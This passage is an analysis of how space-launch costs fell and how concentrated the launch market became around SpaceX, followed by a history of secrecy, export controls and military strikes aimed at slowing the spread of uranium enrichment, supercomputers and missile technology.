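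For each type of rocket, Terzi and Nicoli divided the cost of getting one more vehicle ready for launch by the most the rocket could lift to low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly. This let them compare rockets designed for different orbits, but it makes launch look cheaper than it was, because many rockets fly partly empty. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, its Falcon 9 rocket can lift about 23 tonnes if SpaceX throws the whole vehicle away. Since 2023 it has carried an average of 13 tonnes. If a launch costs $46 million, the cost is $2,000 per kilogram of capacity but about $3,500 per kilogram carried.

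The estimates also leave out research and development. In 2025 SpaceX spent $3.0 billion developing Starship, its next rocket, or more than $1,350 per kilogram it launched that year. *Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists nearly 6,800 launches that had reached orbit by the end of 2025, so the study also omits about a third of launches. These gaps make individual years uncertain but are unlikely to explain a fall of more than twentyfold.

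Launch costs still fell more slowly than computing costs. Nordhaus found that, after 1980, the cost of a calculation fell by about 47% a year. At that rate, computing became 96% cheaper in about five years, a drop that took launch 65 years.

### The learning rate

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time its makers doubled the total number they had built. Terzi and Nicoli found a similar pattern in launch:

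c = AM^β

Here c is the average cost per kilogram, M is the total payload capacity launched up to that date, and A is a constant. They estimated β at about −0.34, so each doubling of M multiplies the cost by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79. Their learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is 21.2%.

Each doubling of the total payload launched multiplies the cost per kilogram by 0.788, so four doublings reduce a cost of $10,000 to about $3,860, a drop of about 61%. But each doubling takes twice as much new payload as the one before. An industry that has launched 1,000 tonnes must launch another 1,000 for its first doubling and another 8,000 for its fourth.

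Terzi and Nicoli found a learning rate of 17% before 1989 and 44% afterwards. They take this as early evidence that Cold War competition between states improved efficiency less than the private investment and international cooperation that followed. *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* (2026), a summary from Terzi's own institution, the Bennett School of Public Policy, describes costs as falling over two and a half times faster after the Berlin Wall came down.

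That is true for each doubling of the total launched, but not for each year. Costs fell roughly 11% a year between 1960 and the early 1970s, but only about 5% a year from the early 1990s to 2025. In the 1960s the industry had launched so little that its total doubled quickly. By 1989 the total was much larger, so doubling it took longer. With costs falling 44% per doubling, it took fewer than three doublings to go from $20,000 to $3,868. The two superpowers therefore cut costs quickly at first and then stopped, which an average for the whole Cold War hides.

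Most of the 21.2% reduction came from new designs and from payloads moving to cheaper rockets, rather than from practice with the same rocket. Terzi and Nicoli found that costs within families of related rockets fell by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% after the Cold War. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the whole reduction came from payloads moving to cheaper rockets. After 1995, practice also helped, but it contributed less than this movement.

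The average cost of reaching orbit can fall without any rocket becoming cheaper, if more payload moves to the cheaper rocket. For example, if one rocket costs $10,000 per kilogram and another costs $3,000, the average is $8,600 when the cheaper one carries 20% of all payload and $4,400 when it carries 80%. At 80%, the cheaper rocket also dominates the market.

### Projecting the fall forward

Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is about $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. It assumes that capacity keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average rate from 2010 to 2025. Starting from about 4,900 tonnes in 2025, capacity would then total roughly 36,000 tonnes over the five years from 2026 to 2030. McDowell's catalogue contains about 43,700 tonnes of payload up to 2025, so those five years would probably not quite double the historical total.

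One doubling, with a 21.2% reduction, would lower $3,868 to only about $3,050. The forecast reaches $1,600 because it uses the much steeper rate that Terzi and Nicoli estimated for the years since 2010, so it depends on the exceptional pace of those fifteen years continuing.

Terzi and Nicoli tested their method by fitting it to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. Costs fell faster than predicted, which suggests that their new forecast could also underestimate the decline. But once nearly all payloads fly on the cheaper rocket, another large saving would require a new one. They also warn that governments may choose expensive domestic rockets for security, that debris could limit the use of low orbits, and that a dominant company may keep its prices high.

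### Commercial demand and fixed-price contracts

During the Cold War, governments bought launches mainly for defence and prestige, and cared more about reliability than cost. In the 1980s, private companies, which had more reason to seek a low price, began to buy launches for communications satellites. Demand grew much faster once companies started building networks of thousands of small satellites. Yearly payload to orbit grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, and has grown by 31% a year since 2020.

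Governments also changed how they paid. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, a government covers a company's expenses and adds a fee. Suppose a company cuts the cost of a launch from $90 million to $60 million. With a 10% fee, its profit drops from $9 million to $6 million. If the government instead pays a fixed price of $100 million, the company's profit rises from $10 million to $40 million.

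In 2006 NASA began paying companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones in developing a cargo service for the International Space Station. SpaceX received about $400 million, which helped it develop the Falcon 9 rocket and a cargo capsule. SpaceX spent roughly $300 million on the rocket, and NASA's cost model later estimated that developing it by the agency's usual methods would have cost up to $4 billion. The true saving is uncertain because NASA never built the rocket that way, but the $4 billion estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for there to have been no saving.

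Terzi and Nicoli date the faster fall in costs to 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew, and credit the rocket's partial reusability. But the first Falcon 9s were already cheap, and SpaceX did not land a booster until December 2015 or reuse one until 2017. The 2010 version could lift about 10 tonnes for an advertised price of around $50 million, or about $5,000 per kilogram. That was far cheaper than most earlier rockets. SpaceX, citing NASA, puts the 2010 version at about $2,700 per kilogram, 85% below the historical average of $18,500, but that figure fits a later version better. A simpler design, in-house manufacturing and fixed-price contracts probably explain more of the first saving than reuse does.

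### Reusable boosters

Falcon 9 has two stages. The booster, which carries nine of the rocket's ten engines, lifts it for the first few minutes and then lands upright on the ground or on a ship. The upper stage continues into orbit, and SpaceX builds a new one for every flight. In 2025, 157 of the company's 165 Falcon launches used a booster that had flown before. By March 2026, SpaceX had reflown one booster 34 times.

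Whether reuse saves money depends on how much work a booster needs between flights and how often it flies. Suppose a booster costs $30 million and everything else costs $20 million per launch. If the company throws the booster away after one flight, each launch costs $50 million. If it flies each booster ten times and spends $3 million preparing it for each flight, the average cost falls to $26 million.

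Reusing the booster saves less per kilogram than per launch, because the booster has to keep some fuel for landing and so can carry less payload. If the payload falls from 23 tonnes to 17, the cost per kilogram still falls by 30%, from about $2,170 to $1,530.

The company also needs landing ships, workshops and staff. If these cost $200 million a year, reuse saves money only when the company launches more than eight times a year. At 165 launches a year, these costs add about $1.2 million to each launch. If preparing the booster cost $30 million instead of $3 million, reuse would lose money no matter how often the company launched.

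### The Space Shuttle

NASA's partly reusable Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, was one of the most expensive ways to reach orbit. The programme cost roughly $200 billion in 2010 dollars over 135 flights, or about $1.5 billion per flight. At the maximum payload of 27.5 tonnes, that is about $54,500 per kilogram, the figure given in Orbital Intel's *Launch Cost Per Kg* (2026) and far more than NASA had promised. That figure includes development costs, which Terzi and Nicoli leave out of their estimates. NASA's own figure of about $450 million per mission gives roughly $16,000 per kilogram, still no lower than the inflation-adjusted average for launches in the 1970s and 1980s.

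Much of the Shuttle survived each flight. The orbiter landed on a runway and ships recovered the two solid-fuel boosters from the sea, but NASA discarded the huge external fuel tank. Technicians then had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles, service the main engines, and dismantle and refill the boosters. This took months and required a large permanent staff.

NASA paid that workforce however often the Shuttle flew, and the Shuttle averaged only four or five flights a year. If staff and facilities cost $3 billion a year, that is $600 million per flight with five flights and $120 million with 25. The Shuttle also needed astronauts on board even to deliver a satellite, which added weight and safety work. After the Challenger disaster killed seven astronauts in 1986, the US government largely stopped using the Shuttle for commercial satellites, so it lost customers who could have filled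 more flights.

SpaceX recovers Falcon 9's booster and its fairing, the shell that protects the payload during the climb. Neither reaches orbital speed, so both are exposed to much less heat than the Shuttle's orbiter was. SpaceX can quickly prepare them to fly again and has enough payloads to fly them often. The Shuttle had neither advantage, so recovering more of the vehicle did not make it cheaper.

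### SpaceX's share

SpaceX's share of launch depends on what one counts. *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, from the American consultancy BryceTech, puts the mass of spacecraft launched worldwide in 2025 at 2,700 tonnes. SpaceX says it launched 2,213 tonnes, or 82% of that. McDowell's worldwide total is 3,194 tonnes, which lowers the share to 69%, though he may count some spacecraft that SpaceX leaves out. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) cites a count of 324 orbital launch attempts, which excludes Starship's suborbital tests.

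| Measure for 2025 | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|
| Spacecraft launched | 85% |
| Payload mass | 69–82% |
| Orbital launch attempts | 51% |
| Launch attempts, excluding SpaceX's launches for itself | 21% |
| The same, also excluding China and Russia | 47% |

The last two rows are much lower because most SpaceX launches carry satellites for Starlink, its own internet service. Of the 202 launches that were not for Starlink, SpaceX made 43. Another 110 were on Chinese and Russian rockets, mostly for customers that national policy and export rules prevent from using SpaceX. SpaceX made almost half of the remaining 92.

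The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) made the second-most launches, with 68, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). Rocket Lab, an American company that flies mainly from New Zealand, made 18, and Russia's Roscosmos made 17. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for launches is about 3,100, similar to that for uranium enrichment. If the index is calculated by mass launched instead, SpaceX's 82% share alone contributes more than 6,700 points.

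More states can now reach orbit, even though launch has become more concentrated. In 1960 only the Soviet Union and the United States had launched satellites. Today nine states have their own orbital rockets: the United States, Russia, China, Japan, India, Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea. European countries share a tenth programme. Many of these rockets fly only a few times a year, but they let their governments launch military satellites without relying on a foreign supplier.

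The US government depends on SpaceX more than the worldwide launch count suggests. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main American national-security launch programme and all five American missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). American military launch was already concentrated before SpaceX arrived. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their government launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, which had most large military launches to itself for nearly a decade, until SpaceX broke that monopoly and then took most of the work.

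### Starlink and the number of flights

SpaceX would not fly so often without Starlink. The figures below come from its share-offering document.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches for customers | 33 | 45 | 43 |
| Falcon launches for SpaceX itself | 63 | 89 | 122 |
| Customers' payload (tonnes) | 205 | 282 | 312 |
| SpaceX's own payload (tonnes) | 1,005 | 1,418 | 1,901 |

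SpaceX's own satellites accounted for 86% of the mass it launched in 2025 and for most of its growth. Customer launches fell slightly that year, then dropped from 12 in the first quarter of 2025 to seven in the first quarter of 2026. Launches for SpaceX itself rose from 24 to 33 between the same two quarters.

Reuse made it affordable for SpaceX to launch thousands of Starlink satellites, and those launches kept its reusable rockets flying regularly. Frequent flights spread the cost of launch pads, ships and staff over more missions and gave engineers more experience. That lowered the cost of adding satellites, which could serve more subscribers, whose fees could pay for more launches. SpaceX could also launch its own satellites instead of waiting for outside customers to finish building theirs.

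Starlink also helps pay for Starship, SpaceX's next rocket. In 2025 the division that runs Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the launch division lost $657 million after spending $3.0 billion on Starship's development. A rival that only sells launches has to get development money from investors, a government or a wealthy owner.

Starlink widened a lead that SpaceX already had. The company was already landing and reusing boosters when it launched its first large batch of Starlink satellites in 2019. In the earlier reuse example, 43 customer launches a year alone would be more than enough to make reuse pay, though fixed costs would be $4.7 million per launch instead of $1.2 million.

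Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) model this effect of experience in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*. In their model, past launches make a company's rockets cheaper and more reliable, and the government can consider the future when it chooses a supplier. If it always buys from whichever company is cheapest today, that company gains more experience and its rivals fall further behind. Paying a rival more now could preserve competition later, but only if the rival uses the experience to catch up.

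### Costs and prices

SpaceX has kept much more of the recent saving than it has passed on to customers. It reports that greater reuse of its Falcon rockets reduced depreciation costs in its launch division by $240 million in 2025. If the whole saving came from that year's 43 customer launches, it was about $5.6 million per launch. Yet the average price per launch stayed roughly the same.

The launch division's revenue rose from $3.8 billion to $4.1 billion that year, while the direct cost of providing its services fell from $1.5 billion to $1.4 billion. These figures cover spacecraft and government development work as well as launches, and New Space Economy, an industry website, points out that they don't give the cost of a single Falcon 9 flight. But they show that SpaceX's costs can fall without its prices falling too.

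A company with little competition can base its price on what the customer would otherwise have to pay. If launching a satellite costs SpaceX $30 million and the cheapest suitable rival charges $90 million, SpaceX can win the contract at $70 million. If its cost falls to $20 million, it has no new reason to charge less. Terzi and Nicoli make the same general point and warn that high prices would also reduce demand, slowing the growth in launches that their forecast relies on.

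The price of launching a small satellite on a shared rocket, where dozens of customers pay by mass, has risen. SpaceX's booking page, *Smallsat Rideshare Program*, lists $350,000 for the first 50 kilograms and $7,000 for each additional kilogram, up from $300,000 and $6,000 in an earlier version. *The Promise Of A World of Low Launch Prices*, an article in the space-industry newsletter Payload, calculates that prices rose 40% over five years. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter in that time, so the real increase was closer to 12%. Payload attributed an earlier rise to both inflation and SpaceX's power to set prices.

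Scarcity is another likely cause. In July 2026 SpaceX limited bookings for shared launches after 2028 because its schedule was so full, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Limits Future Commercial Rideshare Bookings Past 2028 Amid Severe Manifest Saturation* (2026). Prices normally rise when demand exceeds supply, even in a competitive market. But SpaceX decides how much capacity to sell and how much to keep for Starlink, so some of the scarcity is its own choice.

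Some customers pay far more per kilogram. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes a study by a researcher named Kim, who analyzed 88 uncrewed NASA missions launched between 1996 and 2024. The inflation-adjusted price NASA paid per kilogram rose by about 2.8% a year, which would more than double it over the period. It averaged $152,000, nearly forty times Terzi and Nicoli's average cost for 2025. Kim found no statistically significant change in the trend after a new launch provider entered this market in 2016.

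NASA's price differs so much partly because many of its missions need a rocket to themselves. Contrary Research points out that such a customer pays for the whole launch even if its payload uses only part of the rocket's capacity. Launching a 500-kilogram space probe on a $70 million rocket costs $140,000 per kilogram, even if the rocket could lift 20 tonnes to a lower orbit. NASA also buys extra checks and sends many probes far beyond low orbit. Kim's result is therefore poor evidence that rockets became more expensive to build, though it strongly suggests that a lower average cost does not guarantee every customer a lower price.

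### Many satellite owners

Satellite ownership has spread much further than the ability to launch satellites. More than 90 countries have had a satellite in orbit, about nine times the number of independent launch programmes. Universities, start-ups and some schools have also owned satellites. Satellite use has spread further still. In March 2026, Starlink alone had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and other markets.

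Smaller satellites also made reaching orbit cheaper. At $7,000 per kilogram, a five-tonne communications satellite costs $35 million to launch, while a 50-kilogram satellite costs $350,000. Even at the $20,000 per kilogram of the early 1990s, launching the small satellite would have cost only $1 million, far less than launching the large one at the lower price. The cheap, compact electronics that brought computers to households also made small satellites useful. In 2025, satellites under 1,200 kilograms made up 98% of all spacecraft launched, according to BryceTech.

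Shared flights then gave small satellites a practical way to reach orbit. Before SpaceX began selling places on regular shared missions in 2019, owners of small satellites often had to wait for spare room on someone else's launch. A small rocket can take a satellite exactly where its owner wants, but it is expensive per kilogram. Rocket Lab's Electron carries up to 300 kilograms for roughly $8 million, or more than $25,000 per kilogram. SpaceQ, a Canadian space publication, notes that no dedicated small rocket can match SpaceX's price of $7,000 per kilogram. SpaceQ had expected a record number of Canadian payloads in 2026, nearly all on SpaceX's shared flights.

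Satellite ownership is still very uneven. According to McDowell's analysis in Aviation Week, Starlink accounted for two-thirds of the roughly 14,300 active satellites and other payloads in orbit at the end of 2025, leaving nearly 5,000 for everyone else.

Satellite owners need launches less often than nuclear utilities need enrichment. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, but a satellite can work for five to fifteen years without another launch. SpaceX can still delay a company that needs new satellites to complete or maintain its network, and that company may be trying to compete with SpaceX's own network, Starlink.

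### Rivals and Starship

SpaceX's rivals need to build a cheap reusable rocket and fly it often. SmallSat News (2026) reports that Avio, an Italian rocket maker, needs huge investment for its planned increase from four launches a year to six. SpaceX makes two launches in less than a week. Many smaller companies will probably survive on government contracts or on customers who need an unusual orbit, without threatening SpaceX's share of the mass launched to orbit.

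China is better placed than most rivals because it has a large protected market and plans its own internet networks, Guowang and Qianfan, which need thousands of satellites. It launched 93 times in 2025, second only to the United States. In December 2025 two new Chinese rockets designed for reuse, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights, but both boosters crashed while trying to land. Terzi and Nicoli expect reusable Chinese rockets to enter service before 2040.

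China has not yet reduced the American lead in payload mass. Partway through 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages showed that American owners accounted for 85% of the year's payload tonnage, the same share as in 2025, and Chinese owners for 10%. If China catches up, its customers will gain more than SpaceX's, because few American or European satellite owners can use Chinese rockets. The world could then have two dominant suppliers without much more competition for either group of customers.

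Blue Origin, owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, could offer American customers more choice. Its large New Glenn rocket reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, and the company landed a booster that November. Terzi and Nicoli estimate New Glenn's initial cost at about $1,500 per kilogram. Amazon is a large customer because it needs to launch its internet satellites, although it has bought launches from several companies, including SpaceX. But in June 2026 Blue Origin was still planning New Glenn's return to flight, according to a headline in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026), so it had not yet reached the steady flight rate needed for reuse to save money.

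SpaceX is trying to replace Falcon 9 with Starship, which is designed to be fully reusable and to lift 100 tonnes. The company says it aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. Terzi and Nicoli cite an initial estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram. Either figure depends on SpaceX recovering and reusing the upper stage, which has to survive the heat of returning from orbit, as the Shuttle did.

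On 28 September 2026 Starship reached orbit for the first time and released working Starlink satellites. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and the mission was shorter than planned (Boyle 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). A second orbital flight on 13 November released 26 larger Starlink satellites. SpaceX had intended to catch the booster with the launch tower's mechanical arms, but a problem forced it to divert the booster to the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded (UA.News, *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*). SpaceX had already reused boosters of an earlier Starship design, but none of the current version, and it has not yet shown that Starship can deliver satellites cheaply.

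SpaceX expects Falcon launches to peak in 2025 or 2026 as it moves missions to Starship, according to an executive quoted in Space4Peace's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*. A full Starship would carry as much as seven or eight average Falcon 9 flights. If the move to Starship succeeds, SpaceX's share of launches could fall even as its share of the mass carried to orbit rises.

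## Did secrecy, export controls and force slow the spread?

Governments tried to slow the spread of these technologies by classifying designs, refusing export licences and sometimes bombing plants. These measures often delayed rivals and raised their costs, but they rarely stopped a determined government permanently.

### Secrecy about centrifuges

In 1960 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission believed West Germany had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world. The Germans and the Dutch wanted to make reactor fuel without depending on American supplies, and did not keep their research secret. Brazil had already bought some machines. One official, Algie Wells, warned the State Department that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. He added that classifying American research might achieve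 nothing if the German work stayed public.

The Commission's director of classification, C. L. Marshall, worried that an unfriendly country such as China might buy centrifuges on the open market. He wanted the Germans and the Dutch to cooperate with the United States in secret. Philip Farley, who advised the secretary of state on atomic energy, doubted that West Germany would agree. He thought both governments might control exports of the machines. But if West Germany suddenly made its research secret, its neighbours might suspect it of building a bomb. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, could ask its members to classify the work, but then France would see it, and the United States had not cleared the French atomic agency to receive such secrets.

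The Commission's staff knew that classification could protect only the newest advances, so they also recommended safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade. The Commission approved talks in April 1960, and the German and Dutch governments soon agreed to classify their research. By then the most useful information was getting out through the United States. In Virginia that July, Gernot Zippe finished his report on the Soviet-style centrifuge, and the US government published it. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. When the Commission classified further work, Zippe was excluded as a foreigner and took his knowledge back to his German employer.

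In 1964 the contractor Union Carbide estimated how much sooner a country could build a centrifuge plant if it knew about the American work. A highly industrialised country would need eight years without that knowledge and five with it. A country with limited industry would need nine years without it and seven with it. The least industrialised countries could not build a plant alone, but could in about nine years with foreign advisers and imported equipment. On these figures, perfect secrecy would have delayed most countries with some industry by two or three years. The estimates are rough, since Union Carbide's 1960 study had put the time for an advanced country at only five years.

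### The Khan network

Dutch secrecy failed to keep centrifuge designs from Pakistan in the mid-1970s. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and could visit Urenco's plant at Almelo. He copied centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Within a few years Pakistan had used the designs, along with equipment from several foreign companies, to build its secret plant at Kahuta.

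Much of that equipment was dual-use, meaning it had civilian as well as military uses. Export lists of the time covered complete centrifuges but few of their parts. In 1978 the British government learned that a company in Britain had legally sold Pakistan inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain restricted further sales, and Pakistan then tried to buy components through Canada and assemble inverters itself. The National Security Archive describes American attempts to stop the programme as half-hearted, because the United States had Cold War reasons to stay on good terms with Pakistan. Pakistan's success is therefore weak evidence about what strict controls could have done.

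Khan went on to supply other governments. Wood and colleagues trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's network had some of Libya's parts made in Malaysia, where export rules were looser than in Europe. In October 2003 American and European authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. The seizure clearly hurt a programme that could not make its own parts, but Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States over sanctions, so it may have been ready to stop anyway.

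### The dispute over export controls

Kemp told MIT News that technology had once been a barrier to centrifuge programmes but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks governments should put more effort into reducing the threats that lead states to want a bomb, but he does not want to abolish controls. Nextgov reports that he considers them useful against high-performance centrifuges and other ways of making bomb material. In Jenkins's account of his argument, controls also force a government to develop its own machines and spend time finding out why those machines fail.

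David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, puts much more weight on foreign supplies. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) point out that roughly two dozen countries had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and that almost all of them relied on foreign goods in important ways. Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and North Korea are the main centrifuge examples. Albright and his colleagues doubt that a developing country could make large numbers of even simple centrifuges without outside help. They also think a government would prefer a slightly more advanced machine, which takes similar commitment and produces more but is harder to build without imports.

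Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kemp's average of about two years is how long programmes took to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. Albright and colleagues estimate the time until a plant can make significant amounts of weapons-grade uranium. The Soviet Union took almost 15 years to reach that point, including the time spent inventing the modern centrifuge. Albright and colleagues think a country starting without detailed designs might now need ten years.

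Much of the gap comes from the number of machines needed. The Soviet pilot plant of 1957 had at most 3,000 centrifuges, each performing about half a separative work unit (SWU) a year, for a total of at most 1,500 SWU a year. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a standard allowance for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU. A country with equally weak machines would need about 10,000 of them to make one bomb's worth a year. It might design the machine in two years, then spend several more making thousands of copies and learning to run them together. Export controls have their best chance of working in those later years, when the country is placing large orders for metal, pumps and valves.

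Kemp and Albright also disagree about how much a beginner can learn from published sources. Kemp argues that published information is sufficient. Albright and colleagues say the theory is easy to find, but detailed designs, manufacturing methods and solutions to everyday operating problems are not. Houston Wood, a centrifuge engineer, has written with both Kemp and Albright, so the disagreement is not simply between two groups with different technical facts.

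A country that bought parts abroad may have done so because they were cheaper or better than its own, not because it had to. To show that controls prevented a programme from succeeding, a historian would need an example of a government that had money and competent engineers and kept trying, but still failed because it could neither buy nor make some essential item. Libya wanted the equipment but also managed its programme badly, so it is not a good example.

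Showing that controls delayed a programme requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a supplier refuses to sell a valve and the programme takes a year to find another. The refusal delays the programme by a year if the centrifuges are otherwise ready, but not if they need another year of work anyway. If a smuggler delivers the valve on time at three times the normal price, the controls have only raised the programme's costs. To measure the delay, a historian would have to know when engineers ordered each part, when they received or replaced it, and what else held them up, but most governments keep such records secret.

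The known cases show that controls made programmes more expensive and probably delayed some of them. There is much less evidence that controls alone prevented a competent government from enriching uranium. There is also little evidence that foreign supplies made no difference, since most developing countries that sought a bomb went to great trouble to get them.

Controls can also expose a secret programme. Albright and colleagues recommend that governments and companies share lists of important goods so that they can spot unusual combinations of orders. This works best against a country that buys equipment abroad, since a government that makes everything at home places no suspicious orders. Kemp argues that a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. Strict controls could therefore lead the most capable governments to make their own equipment, which would make their programmes harder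 to find.

### Attacks on Iran's plants

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Iran had three declared enrichment plants in operation, two at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow, with more than 20,000 centrifuges between them. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) uses satellite images to assess the damage, because inspectors could not visit. The attacks destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, badly damaged the underground halls of both plants there, and probably did very significant damage at Fordow. They also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan, which makes it harder for Iran to replace the centrifuges.

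The enriched uranium was harder to destroy. Just before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By the IAEA's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done at 60%, so a plant much smaller than those at Natanz could do the rest. The stockpile probably survived the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

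The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. Earlier in February, satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in June 2026 that most people believed the stockpile was still near Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) names Fordow and two tunnel sites at or near Natanz as other places where some of it may be buried.

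By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the IAEA's growing concern about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran announced the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has in storage, because Iran shut inspectors out of the centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

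Force had a more visible effect on Iran's enrichment than export controls did. Iranian officials said in 2025 that bomb damage had stopped enrichment. In October 2026, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. That suggests a delay of at least 16 months at the known sites. But the attacks also ended most inspections, so nobody outside Iran can rule out a small secret plant. The IAEA cannot account for the uranium, but this does not show that Iran is making a bomb with it.

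The longer-term effect depends on whether the attacks make Iran's leaders want a bomb more. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it set back Iraq's attempt to obtain plutonium, but Iraq then greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians still disagree about whether Iraq would have done so without the attack.

### Thresholds for fast computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Japanese, made the fastest machines, and supercomputers were hard to smuggle because they were large and needed a lot of support from their makers. Soviet engineers instead copied IBM's System/360 and produced their first versions in 1972, eight years after IBM announced it. Both the controls and weak Soviet manufacturing contributed to that lag.

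After the Cold War the US government relied on performance thresholds to control computer exports. It calculated each computer's speed from its design, in millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export anything above a set level. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. For the group that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, the limit was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The government then had to raise the limits repeatedly.

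| Date announced | Limit for civilian buyers in this group |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Five of the increases came within two and a half years. Without them, the rules would soon have covered ordinary office equipment. In 1999 export rules still treated Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer because of its speed, so Apple made a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

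Connecting ordinary processors also undermined the limits. In 1994 researchers working for NASA linked 16 cheap processors into a cluster called Beowulf, which divided a calculation among them. Four years later, scientists at Los Alamos built a cluster of about 70 standard machines for roughly $150,000, and it ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

Suppose the limit is 7,000 and an ordinary computer scores 1,000. A buyer can import 100 of these computers without a licence and link them into a cluster. Even if the cluster wastes 70% of its capacity while processors wait for data from one another, it delivers the equivalent of 30,000, more than four times the limit. Clusters of the 1990s did waste much of their power on problems that required processors to exchange results constantly, so purpose-built supercomputers remained better for some military work. But the limit did little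 to restrict work that could be divided neatly among processors.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, criticised the 1995 decision to relax the controls because officials had not properly studied how countries of concern might use faster computers. It also found that American companies still dominated the market abroad, which suggests that controls could deny some buyers the best machines. In December 2000 it concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective, largely because buyers could link them together, and called for a thorough study of alternatives.

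Export controls were hard to enforce even for large machines. In 1996 and 1997 American companies supplied computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without the required licences, and an IBM subsidiary later paid an $8.5 million fine. India responded to American restrictions by setting up its own supercomputing centre, which built the PARAM 8000 in 1991 by linking British-made processors. The restrictions probably kept India from using the fastest machines for some years, but they also gave it a reason to learn to build its own.

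Export controls on computers were never likely to stop a country from designing a basic nuclear weapon. The United States had designed most of its arsenal on computers slower than a good desktop machine of the late 1990s. At best, controls could deny a rival the fastest computers of the day, which mattered only if the rival needed them.

### Missiles and satellites

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement to coordinate export rules, which now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets, including space launchers, that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, as well as their main components. Members promise to refuse nearly all such exports. The agreement is not a treaty and does not bind non-members.

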